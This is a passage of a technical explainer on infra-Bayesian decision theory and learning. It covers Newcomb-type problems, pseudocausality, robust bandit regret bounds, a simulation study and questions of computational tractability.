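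To plan, the agent only needs to know which histories Murphy can produce against each policy. A law assigns each policy an infradistribution over histories. It is the infra-Bayesian counterpart of an environment, and Kosoy and Appel called it a belief function in 2020. An ordinary environment is a law that assigns each policy a single distribution. The law for Newcomb's problem assigns the one-boxing policy the history in which the agent takes only box B and finds $1,000,000, and the two-boxing policy the history in which it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

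Kosoy and Appel also require laws to be continuous, which means that a change of policy in the distant future can have only a small effect now. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this allows an Omega that fills the box only if it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds. An Omega that fills the box only if it predicts one-boxing forever is ruled out, because two-boxing even once in the distant future would empty today's box. Kosoy and Appel use continuity to prove that a best policy exists.

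### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

The same construction works for counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent's policy is to pay. If Murphy predicts payment, the policy is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If Murphy predicts refusal, there is a 1/2 chance that the coin lands heads, the agent pays, and the agent enters Nirvana. Murphy therefore predicts payment. If the agent's policy is instead to refuse, Murphy predicts refusal and the agent gets $0, so paying is the better policy.

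Now suppose the coin has landed heads. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay, because they can no longer gain anything by paying. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the tails branch's contribution to expected value as a constant. Under the prediction of payment, the constant is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 and the scale factor is 1/2, so paying is worth $5,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, as before. Refusing is consistent only with the prediction of refusal, whose constant is 0, so refusing is worth $0 and the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

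Updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, gives the same answer. Kosoy says that nobody had fully formalized this theory before infra-Bayesianism. She considers an agent that repeatedly faces a finite decision problem, with an Omega that can predict what the agent would do in any situation. She claims that if the agent's prior includes the right hypothesis, its payoff converges to that of the updateless policy. This holds only for problems that satisfy a condition called pseudocausality, which the next case explains.

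A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* suspected that Nirvana was only evidential decision theory in another form, with zero probability on wrong predictions. Someone who replied agreed about Newcomb's problem but pointed out that the two theories differ on counterfactual mugging.

This construction need not persuade a committed two-boxer, because it compares whole policies and lets the prediction vary with them, while a causal decision theorist compares actions with the contents of the box held fixed. Kosoy contributes a precise hypothesis that a learning agent can adopt from experience, and a guarantee about what the agent will then earn.

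### When nobody can prove Omega wrong

In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees the contents of both boxes before it chooses. In one version, Omega puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing box B full. The agent's best policy is to one-box when box B is full, which earns $1,000,000.

Suppose the agent would one-box if box B is full and take both boxes if it is empty. Murphy can defeat this policy by predicting that the agent would take both boxes in either case, and so leaving box B empty. The agent sees an empty box, takes both, and gets $1,000. Murphy's prediction about the full box was wrong, but the agent never sees a full box, so it can't refute the prediction and never reaches Nirvana.

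Murphy can do this against every policy, so no policy guarantees more than $1,000. The agent gets that amount by taking both boxes when box B is empty. When the box is full, the agent has no reason to prefer either action, so if it one-boxes, it does so only by luck.

This failure does not occur in every version with transparent boxes. In another version, Omega leaves box B empty only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. If the agent would instead one-box, leaving the box empty would contradict the prediction, so Murphy has to fill it. The best policy is to one-box if box B is empty and two-box if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. The infra-Bayesian agent finds this policy.

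*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (2025), the last post in Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, precisely defines the condition that separates the two versions. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π is also optimal whenever it agrees with π* throughout every history that π has a positive chance of producing.

The first version of transparent Newcomb violates this condition. An agent that always takes both boxes can produce only one history, in which it finds an empty box and gets $1,000. One optimal policy, which one-boxes only if the box is full, would also take both boxes in that history, but always taking both boxes is not optimal. The other optimal policy, which always one-boxes, fails the condition too. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty finds it empty and acts as this policy would, but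 gets nothing.

Kosoy compares pseudocausality to a fairness condition. Some defenders of causal decision theory say that Newcomb's problem unfairly punishes a kind of agent, and one can invent an Omega to punish any agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a fair problem may depend on an agent's actions but not on the algorithm that produces them. Pseudocausality allows the environment to respond to what the agent would do in other situations, as long as those situations have some chance of occurring. Kosoy is not sure that this is the right condition for fairness.

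### Imperfect predictors

A small error rate solves the problem in transparent Newcomb. Suppose Omega fills the box with probability ε even when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes. If Omega wrongly predicts this of an agent that one-boxes on a full box, the agent has a chance ε of contradicting the prediction. If Nirvana is infinitely good, any chance of it makes the expected reward infinite, so Murphy has to predict correctly for any ε above zero.

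An infinite reward is awkward in a theory whose other rewards lie between 0 and 1. Gelb instead uses losses between 0 and 1 and lets Murphy pick the largest expected loss. Her basic object, a contribution, gives outcomes nonnegative weights that may add up to less than 1. The missing weight is the probability of a contradiction, and it adds no loss. If reward is 1 minus loss, a contribution is an a-measure whose constant equals the missing weight, so a contradiction gets the maximum reward of 1.

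A supracontribution is a closed convex set of contributions that also contains everything obtained by lowering the weights of a member. Gelb calls such sets fuzzy because a probability distribution can belong to one partially. Its degree of membership is the largest p for which p times the distribution is in the set. She calls ordinary credal sets crisp.

In her model, a hidden state records which policy Omega predicted and what the agent has observed in the current round. Murphy may choose any prediction at the start of each round. As long as the agent's actions match the prediction, observations follow the probabilities given in the problem. If an action doesn't match, the weight on that history drops to zero.

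In her example of XOR blackmail, a house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer's letter demands $1,000 and states that either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if this statement is true. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment is evidence that the house has no termites. But paying has no effect on the termites, and owners who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while those who would refuse lose $10,000.

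Losses are measured in millions of dollars. If the owner's policy is to pay, Murphy can impose a loss of 0.01099 by predicting payment, while predicting refusal would impose none. If the policy is to refuse, the loss is 0.01 under either prediction. When Murphy predicts payment, the letter arrives with probability 0.99, the owner refuses, and that weight disappears. The remaining 0.01 is the case with termites and no letter. Refusing is therefore the better policy, as causal decision theory also recommends. However, causal decision theory fails on Newcomb's problem, and both older theories fail on counterfactual mugging.

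A single round of noisy transparent Newcomb is not enough to favor one-boxing, because a contradiction is no longer infinitely good. Gelb scales losses in this example so that getting $1,001,000 is a loss of 0, getting nothing is a loss of 1, and getting $1,000 is a loss of about 0.999. Suppose Murphy predicts that the agent always takes both boxes. An agent that would one-box if it saw a full box has a loss of 0.999 × (1 − ε), because with probability ε it contradicts the prediction and has a loss of 0. An agent that always takes both boxes has the same loss, because with probability ε it finds a full box and gets $1,001,000.

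Over many rounds, the average losses of the two policies diverge, because one contradiction removes the weight of the entire history, including the losses from all earlier rounds. If ε is 0.01 and Murphy predicts wrongly in every one of 500 rounds, the chance of avoiding a contradiction is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. Murphy does better by predicting wrongly in only some rounds, but gains little from doing so in more than about 1/ε of them, and that share of the rounds approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The average loss of an agent that one-boxes on a full box and two-boxes on an empty one therefore approaches 0.001, the loss from getting $1,000,000 every time, while the average loss of an agent that always takes both boxes stays at about 0.99.

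Gelb states a general theorem for repeated pseudocausal problems. As γ approaches 1, the lowest achievable loss in her model converges to that in the actual problem, and policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the problem. An agent that has the model among its hypotheses and achieves low regret will therefore do as well as possible against Omega. A later section describes a 2026 test of a simulated agent on Newcomb's problem.

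No real predictor is perfect, so pseudocausality excludes few realistic problems. But the theorem is about the long run, and the more accurate the predictor is, the longer the noise takes to help. If Omega errs once in a million rounds, the agent needs on the order of a million rounds before its guarantee improves much. If the agent faces the choice only once, the bounded version gives it no reason to one-box when the box is full.

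Kosoy and Appel offer two other repairs, neither of which fully satisfies Kosoy. In the first, the agent adds the noise itself by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intends. In the agent's model, Omega predicts the intention, and a coin that Omega cannot foresee determines whether the action matches it. Omega then fills the box according to the action that will result. If Omega mispredicts the intention, the coin always has some chance of exposing the error. Learning algorithms often explore at random anyway, but Kosoy sees no deep reason for doing so here, and the random actions slightly reduce the agent's reward. The second repair gives impossible-looking situations an infinitesimal probability, which is enough for infinite Nirvana to deter Murphy. This covers perfect predictors but makes the mathematics considerably more complicated.

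One can also specify the law directly, without deriving it from a set of environments. For perfect transparent Newcomb, the law would assign the history with the million dollars to every policy that one-boxes when it sees a full box. Kosoy and Appel call such laws acausal, and their basic results on updating and optimal policies hold for them too. However, one can no longer picture the agent as uncertain which of several ordinary environments it is in.

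### Demski's objection about logic

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, thought the failure on transparent Newcomb showed that the theory is about finding actions that do well across a range of possibilities rather than working out what logically makes a program succeed. Kosoy saw some truth in this, because an agent's beliefs must take a form that it can learn. She added that her hypotheses do reflect the structure of these problems, which should let an agent learn them much faster than by blind trial and error.

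Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations, made a similar point in an online exchange with Kosoy about his Troll Bridge problem. An agent gains something by crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses while its logic is inconsistent. The agent acts on what it can prove about the consequences of its actions. Suppose it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its logic were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. The agent can carry out this argument itself, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It therefore does not cross, although the bridge is safe if its logic is consistent.

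Demski said that the problem is interesting only for agents that "respect logic", meaning agents that give probability 1 to what they can prove or probability 0 to what they can refute. He didn't see how to make an infra-Bayesian agent do this. The troll could instead punish a reinforcement learner for crossing as a random exploratory step, but Demski found this too unlike the original to be instructive.

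Kosoy asked for a specific situation in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly because it did not respect logic. Demski conceded that he had none and didn't want to call such an agent defective. He found it plausible that the agent would handle Troll Bridge well, simply by discarding hypotheses that led to poor results. But he objected that nobody would learn from this what the correct reasoning is. He claimed that this insight matters to anyone who wants to understand counterfactuals (claims about what would happen if an agent acted differently), but not that alignment probably requires it. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with a logic based on infra-Bayesianism, but said she didn't know what would result.

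They also disagreed about how beliefs should change. Demski pointed out that people can sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer view without observing anything new. He wanted a theory that allows such changes without having to identify evidence behind them. Kosoy would let an agent run programs and treat their outputs as observations, so that its beliefs about the outside world could change through computation alone. She thought this could reproduce any agent of the kind Demski had in mind, but acknowledged that treating such an agent's reasoning as an opaque program would make learning slow and inefficient. She hoped to avoid most of that inefficiency by giving hypotheses some visible structure.

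Demski preferred to start from logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a kind of betting market. Kosoy said she would be convinced by a theory that kept all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and allowed a wider range of goals. Demski agreed that logical induction was not such a theory, but he suspected that a broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism.

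## Choosing among slot machines with an unknown adversary: regret bounds and a first simulation

Kosoy wants an agent's hypotheses to take a form that it can learn. She and Appel have proved the most about this for bandit problems, a simple kind of repeated choice in which nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the agent has learned. The bird's choice between two levers was a bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.

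In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns every option a credal set over outcomes. The learner knows the list of hypotheses and how much each outcome pays. Before play starts, an adversary secretly picks a hypothesis h* from the list. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* divides each of the T rounds that follow into four steps.

1. The learner picks an option x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution P from the credal set h*(x).
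3. Chance draws an outcome y from P, and the learner observes it.
4. The learner gets the reward r(x, y).

The adversary may pick a different distribution every round, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The value of an option is its worst case under the true hypothesis,

v*(x) = min E_{y∼P}[r(x, y)] over all P in h*(x),

and V* is the value of the best option. The learner's regret is

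R_T = T·V* − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

Suppose the bird has two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, lever 1 gives a seed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9. Under hypothesis B, the ranges are swapped. If A is true, lever 1 has value 0.6 and lever 2 has 0.2, so V* is 0.6. Over 100 rounds, a bird that knew this would expect at least 60 seeds. A bird that tossed a coin each time might get only 40, a regret of 20.

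Now suppose B is true, but the bird starts on lever 1. If the adversary gives seeds there at a rate of 0.6 or more, the bird can't tell that B is true, but it also has no regret. If the adversary gives fewer, the bird's average falls below what A allows, and the bird moves to lever 2. So the adversary can only do damage too small for the bird to notice. Over 10,000 rounds, chance alone moves the average by about 0.005. An adversary that gave seeds at a rate of 0.595 would be hard to detect, and the bird would lose 50 seeds out of 6,000. With 100 times as many rounds, the hidden shortfall per round is a tenth as large, and the total loss is ten times as large. This is why the best regret bounds for such problems usually grow as √T.

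### What to compare the learner with

In a stochastic bandit, each option has one fixed distribution of rewards, and the learner is compared with the option that has the highest mean. A stochastic bandit is a robust bandit in which every credal set has a single member. In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, and the learner is compared with the single option that would have earned the most in hindsight.

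Kosoy's benchmark is easier to meet than the adversarial one. Suppose A is true and the adversary always gives seeds with probability 0.8 on lever 1 and 0.9 on lever 2. A bird that stays on lever 1 earns 0.2 more per round than V*, so its regret in Kosoy's sense is negative. Its regret against the adversarial benchmark, which is lever 2 in hindsight, is 0.1 per round.

The best option in hindsight earns at least V* per round on average, because the option with value V* guarantees that much. An algorithm with low adversarial regret therefore also has low robust regret. With n options, standard algorithms keep adversarial regret to the order of √(nT), so existing algorithms already handle the case of a bird with two levers. Robust bandits become useful when there are very many or infinitely many options.

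Agnostic learning is the main rival approach to handling environments outside the agent's hypotheses. It requires the agent to do about as well as the best policy in some class. Adversarial regret is a simple case, in which each policy sticks to a single option. Such guarantees are much harder to get in reinforcement learning, where a policy can respond to what it has seen.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives an example in which two players play many episodes of a game with H steps. At each step, both pick 0 or 1, and the learner gets a reward of 1 if the two match at the last step. The opponent tosses a fair coin every time, so every learner wins half the episodes on average. Regret compares the learner with the best policy in hindsight among those that can see the opponent's earlier moves. If there are fewer than 2^(H−2) episodes, most have an opening sequence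 of moves that occurs in no other episode. The best policy can recognize these episodes by their openings and play the right last move, so it wins at least three quarters of all episodes. The learner's regret is therefore at least a quarter of the number of episodes. If H is 50, this holds for up to about 280 trillion episodes.

The learner did nothing wrong in this game, and the benchmark rewards a policy for memorizing coin tosses. Kosoy's benchmark would be the value of the game, one half, and the learner's regret would be zero. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also shows that competing with the best response in hindsight can take too much data, and it measures regret against the value of the game instead.

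Another approach accepts that the model is wrong and adds to the regret bound a term that grows with the size of the error. According to *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), this approach typically requires the model to be nearly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations are good in some regions and poor in others. A credal set can be narrow where the model is good and wide where it isn't.

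The robust approach's guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is true, at least as a partial description, and it is weak if the only true hypothesis is very vague. But several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret under all of them must do nearly as well as the most favorable true one guarantees. Suppose the bird also has a hypothesis C, under which lever 2 gives seeds with probability at least 0.85. If lever 2 always gives seeds with probability 0.9, A and C are both true. A bird that stays on lever 1 and earns 0.8 has regret under C, so a good algorithm must learn to pull lever 2.

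### Infinitely many options

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each hypothesis fixes the average number of drivers on the crossing road and the average number of residents who go out, but not how the residents divide between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The reward is minus the total time that drivers wait at red lights. In the worst case, all the residents drive to whichever place has the longer wait, so the city does better by keeping the two waits about equal.

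The division of traffic changes unpredictably, so this is not a stochastic bandit. Algorithms for adversarial bandits don't help either. Because the lights have infinitely many settings, these algorithms would need the reward to vary with the setting in some regular way, but drivers may abruptly change roads once a red light lasts longer than some threshold.

Kosoy instead assumes that the credal sets vary regularly. For each option, a hypothesis imposes linear equations on the average outcome, and the credal set contains every distribution whose average outcome satisfies them. The equations must also be linear in the hypothesis's parameters, but they can depend on the option in any continuous way.

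One of her examples has three possible outcomes, of which only the third pays. The probability distributions over these outcomes form a triangle, whose corners are the distributions that make one outcome certain. Each credal set is a line through the triangle's center, where all three outcomes have probability 1/3. The learner's chosen option turns the line by a known angle from an unknown starting angle that depends on the hypothesis. If the line passes through the paying corner, the adversary can pick the line's other end, where the paying outcome has probability 0. The learner therefore wants the line parallel to the side opposite that corner, because every distribution on it then gives the paying outcome probability 1/3. If the adversary always picked the center, the outcomes would reveal nothing about the angle, but the learner would still get the paying outcome with probability 1/3.

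Her algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), adapts a standard method for stochastic bandits that picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward.

1. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses that it still considers possible, which at first contains all of them.
2. It finds the hypothesis in the set that promises the highest worst-case reward, and picks the option that is best under that hypothesis.
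3. It repeats this option and averages the outcomes until the average would rule out a substantial part of the set.
4. It discards the hypotheses that fit the average poorly, with a tolerance that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of repetitions, and goes back to step 2.

The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the adversary will do under it. As long as the true hypothesis stays in the set, the reward guaranteed by the hypothesis chosen in step 2 is at least V*. While the average outcome fits that hypothesis, the learner gets roughly the guaranteed reward. When it doesn't fit, the learner can shrink the set. If the hypotheses have D parameters, this can happen only about D² times, up to logarithmic factors, before the set is too thin for the remaining errors to matter much.

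Kosoy proves that the regret of IUCB is at most of the order of

(R/S)·D²·W^(5/6)·√T + D²·C,

again up to logarithmic factors. W is the number of independent equations in each hypothesis and C is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards. The number of options doesn't appear, because the learner only ever picks options that are best under some hypothesis.

S and R describe the geometry of the hypotheses. S, which Kosoy calls a sine, measures how steeply the flat surface of solutions to the equations cuts the boundary of the space of outcomes. Suppose the space is a disc of radius 1 and the surface is a line. A line 0.99 from the center meets the edge at a shallow angle and crosses the disc in a segment about 0.28 long. Moving it outward by 0.01 shrinks the segment to a point, while the same move hardly changes the segment for a line through the center. When S is small, a tiny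 error about the hypothesis can therefore cause a large error about the worst case. R roughly measures how unevenly the equations respond to changes in the hypothesis. It is large if some changes in the parameters move the equations for an option much more than other changes of the same size.

S and R both have reasonable values in many natural cases. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month. The chance of symptom A depends on the treatment and on one unknown number for this patient. Symptom B is unpredictable. The chance of symptom C depends on the treatment, on further unknown numbers and on which of the other two symptoms occurred. In this example, S is 1, its best possible value, and R is at most 12.

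Regret grows only as the logarithm of T if certain false hypotheses are easy to detect. Kosoy's condition applies to those that predict at least V* from an option that is actually worse. Their predictions for that option must differ by some minimum amount from everything the true hypothesis allows. The condition can hold in a repeated zero-sum game with unknown payoffs, where earlier bounds grew as √T. But the new bound then includes the number of pairs of moves raised to the power 17/3, a factor of about 255,000 when each side has just three moves.

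Kosoy also looked for lower bounds, to find out which of these quantities a regret bound must depend on. Any bound of the same form must grow at least in proportion to D, about as fast as the square root of 1/S, and as fast as the cube root of R. Her upper bound grows faster in all three, and she doesn't know whether it has to depend on W.

One of her constructions also shows why she requires equations rather than inequalities. If each hypothesis only places the average outcome on one side of some plane in a d-dimensional ball, regret grows at least as fast as T^((d−3)/(d−1)), which is T^0.9 for d = 21. The bird's intervals were also inequalities of this kind, but the bird had only two levers.

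The bound is also loose for ordinary stochastic linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a fixed linear function of D features of the option. They are a special case of Kosoy's setting, and her bound for them is of order D²√T. An algorithm by Dani, Hayes and Kakade had already achieved D√T, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. With 20 features, her bound is about 20 times too large. Appel and Kosoy closed this gap in 2025 with a bound proportional to D for robust linear bandits with finitely many options and outcomes.

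### Which hypotheses can be learned

The improvement came from a more general theory. In 2021, Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward a learner may have to give up while finding out almost nothing. Let f_M(a) be the expected reward of option a under a model M, and V_M the highest such reward. Let M̄ be the learner's current estimate. The learner picks a distribution p over options to minimize the largest value of

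V_M − E_{a∼p}[f_M(a)]

over all models M in the class for which

E_{a∼p}[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here D is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The condition selects the models that the learner could hardly tell apart from M̄ by drawing options from p. The coefficient is the regret under the worst of these models.

Suppose exactly one of a million levers gives seeds, and let M̄ be the estimate that none does. Any p gives some lever a probability of at most one in a million. The model in which this lever gives seeds differs from M̄ only at that lever, so its average squared distance from M̄ is at most 0.000001. If ε is 0.001 or more, this model passes the test, and the learner's regret under it is almost 1 per round. In the regret bound, ε shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so the bound becomes useful only after about a million rounds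 or more. The password terminal discussed earlier has the same problem.

Appel and Kosoy made three changes to cover models that assign credal sets.

- The distance runs in one direction. It is small when the estimate's set lies almost inside the model's set, because a vague model can produce whatever a more precise one can. A lever that pays "at least 0.6" can look exactly like one that pays 0.7.
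- The learner's own reward is the one expected under M̄ instead of M. The adversary need not be doing the worst that M allows, so M's lower expectation would be the wrong figure for what the learner actually gets.
- The cutoff is soft. A model whose average squared distance is 2ε² still counts, but with half its weight. Without this change, Appel and Kosoy could not guarantee anything about models just beyond the limit.

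The resulting algorithm alternates between estimating and deciding. Each round, an estimator predicts the outcome of every option, the learner draws an option from the distribution p that attains the minimum, and it discards any model that has drifted too far from the estimates so far. Its regret is at most

2T·dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here dec(ε) is the robust coefficient for the worst possible estimate, β limits the estimator's total inaccuracy, α limits how much it overestimates rewards in total, and δ is the probability that these limits fail.

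In the ordinary theory, an accurate estimator can't be too optimistic for long, but with credal sets it can. Suppose that under the true model an option pays at least 0.7, the environment always pays 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is fully consistent with the model but too high every time.

Appel and Kosoy's estimator is a prediction market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 theorem on incomplete models, with a bettor for each hypothesis. They add another bettor, the pessimist, who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. No bettor can keep winning, so the market can't go on overestimating the reward by too much for long. For a finite class of N hypotheses, α grows as √T, and β is at most ln(2N/δ) however long the game lasts. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, that bound is about 12.

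The lower bound on regret is weaker than its counterpart in the ordinary theory. If the coefficient shrinks as √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4), ignoring the estimator's errors, while the lower bound grows as √T. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, the upper bound grows as √T and the lower bound doesn't apply. Together the two bounds still separate the learnable classes from the others. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and an estimator exists whose errors grow more slowly than T, then an algorithm can keep the growth of regret to a power of T with exponent below 1. No algorithm can do this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

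### From single choices to episodes

This theory also applies to problems other than bandits, because an "option" can be a whole policy for an episode of many steps, and the "outcome" can be everything that happens in that episode. Appel and Kosoy apply it to robust Markov decision processes, which are mathematically games between two players with opposed interests, where the second player picks the transitions.

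Tian and colleagues studied such games in 2020, for a learner that cannot see its opponents' actions. They gave the first algorithm whose regret against the value of the game grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, at a rate of T^(2/3). Their bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponents have. For episodes with H steps, S states and A actions, it is of order H²·(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), while Appel and Kosoy's bound is of order H·√(S³AT). One factor of H in the difference between the two bounds comes only from scaling the rewards differently.

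The newer bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the extra H, it is smaller than the older bound only after S⁷·A episodes, which is 40 million with 10 states and 4 actions. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm also requires too much computation to be practical, which the next section discusses.

*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) continues this line of work with a stricter benchmark, which takes the worst case only over the policies that the opponent actually used. If the opponent never changes its policy, the learner must do as well as the best response to that policy. The benchmark is therefore much less lenient toward a learner that plays too cautiously against a harmless opponent.

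Appel and Kosoy suggest several uses for robust models. A household robot could have precise beliefs about how objects move but only sets of probabilities for what people do, since their behavior may depend on how the robot treated them before. A self-driving car could treat other drivers' habits the same way, along with whatever comes into range of its sensors. A program that manages investments could allow for traders who study its past behavior to profit from it. The theorems don't yet cover these examples, because they assume that every episode starts from the same state, and a car that crashes doesn't return to the state it started in.

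### A first simulation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. The learner stores an infradistribution as a finite list of a-measures, the corner points of the set. These are enough to find the lowest value, and the infra-Bayesian update creates no new corners. The learner always follows the policy with the highest lower expectation and, unlike IUCB, does not explore deliberately. The implementation handles only problems without states, so it does not test the results on episodes.

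The first experiment checked the program. On four bandits with two levers each, an agent with a single a-measure behaved identically to a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses, as the theory requires.

In the second, lever 1 paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and lever 2 with one between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picked lever 2, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. An agent certain that the probability is 0.7 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2 always picks lever 1, and may average only 0.3.

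We can conclude little about Bayesian agents in general from this comparison, because an agent with this kind of certainty cannot learn. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also pick lever 2. They measure regret against the better lever in the actual environment. In the worst case, the infra-Bayesian agent then loses 0.3 per step and an agent that always picks lever 1 loses 0.5, so both regrets grow linearly. By Kosoy's definition, the infra-Bayesian agent has no regret here, since V* is 0.4. Linear regret in this experiment therefore doesn't contradict her theorems, but it shows how much reward an agent can miss while satisfying them. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay on lever 2 even if lever 1 paid more for a thousand steps in a row.

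The third experiment was Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent picks a probability p of one-boxing, and a predictor of accuracy q reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2q − 1) + (1 − q). The agent's expected payoff is therefore

11 − 10q + p(20q − 11),

which rises with p if q is above 0.55 and falls if q is below it. In the simulation, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at this accuracy and earned the optimal reward on both sides of it. However, the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment confirms that the program can evaluate policies when the environment depends on them. It does not test whether an agent could discover from experience that it faces a predictor.

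In the fourth experiment, the agent has to learn which of two levers pays more often. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. In a safe world, nothing else happens. In a risky world, the lever that pays more often also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which lever pays more often, but not to whether the world is risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that pick the lever with the higher expected reward.

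| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 0.65 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |

These figures fit runs of 100 steps with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped lever. Each such pull then adds an average of 1,000 × 0.01 − 0.4 = 9.6 to the regret. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the trapped lever once and then avoids it. The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior typically pulls it more than 60 times, which is about how many pulls it takes for a first catastrophe to occur and change its beliefs. Posterior sampling hardly helps, with a median regret of 595.2.

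A Bayesian with the right prior does as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the risky worlds and far better in the mostly safe ones. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse lever 99 times out of 100. Once the agent has found the better lever, it avoids that lever because it would be the trapped one if the world were risky. The Bayesian also has lower mean regret, since the rare risky worlds add only about 6 to it (1 percent of roughly 610).

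The agent is cautious because its designers combined the safe and risky worlds in a union, from which Murphy can always choose a risky one. If they had instead given the two kinds of world prior weights, the agent would have behaved like a Bayesian with those weights, even if they were badly wrong.

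## Making the learner fast enough to run

A regret bound limits how much reward a learner loses, but not how long it computes between rounds. In the last section, the bound on the estimator's inaccuracy grew only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, there can be 2^100 of them, a number whose natural logarithm is about 69. But a learner that checked every hypothesis once per round would need more than 10^30 steps for each choice. Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their work does not address computational efficiency.

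Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This standard is too weak for a learner, because an algorithm that needs 2^n steps for a problem of size n could act at random for the first 2^n rounds and only then start computing. Its running time would be polynomial in the number of rounds T, and its regret would still eventually become a negligible share of T. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026), Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak therefore also require regret to stay below T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the problem's size, for some fixed α above zero.

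### The frugal universal prior

Kosoy thinks an efficient general agent needs what she calls a frugal universal prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the properties it should have.

1. It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
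4. If there are no traps, an algorithm can learn in polynomial time with a good regret bound.

AIXI's prior makes planning and learning infeasible, while priors over Markov decision processes with few states cover too few environments. Twenty objects with ten possible states each have 10^20 joint states, and the standard algorithms treat every joint state separately.

It is also unclear what a good regret bound would be. The password terminal example from the first section rules out any bound that grows only moderately with the length of the environment's description and the number of steps between states. For a password of n binary digits, both quantities are about n, so such a bound might be n × n × √T.

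When n = 40, an agent that tries the passwords one by one needs about 2^39 attempts on average, or 22 trillion keystrokes. If it plays for that many steps and gets a reward of 1 per step once it is in, its expected regret is about 16 trillion. The bound is only 1,600 × √(22 trillion), or about 7.5 billion. Other powers also fail once n is large enough, because 2^n eventually outgrows every power of n.

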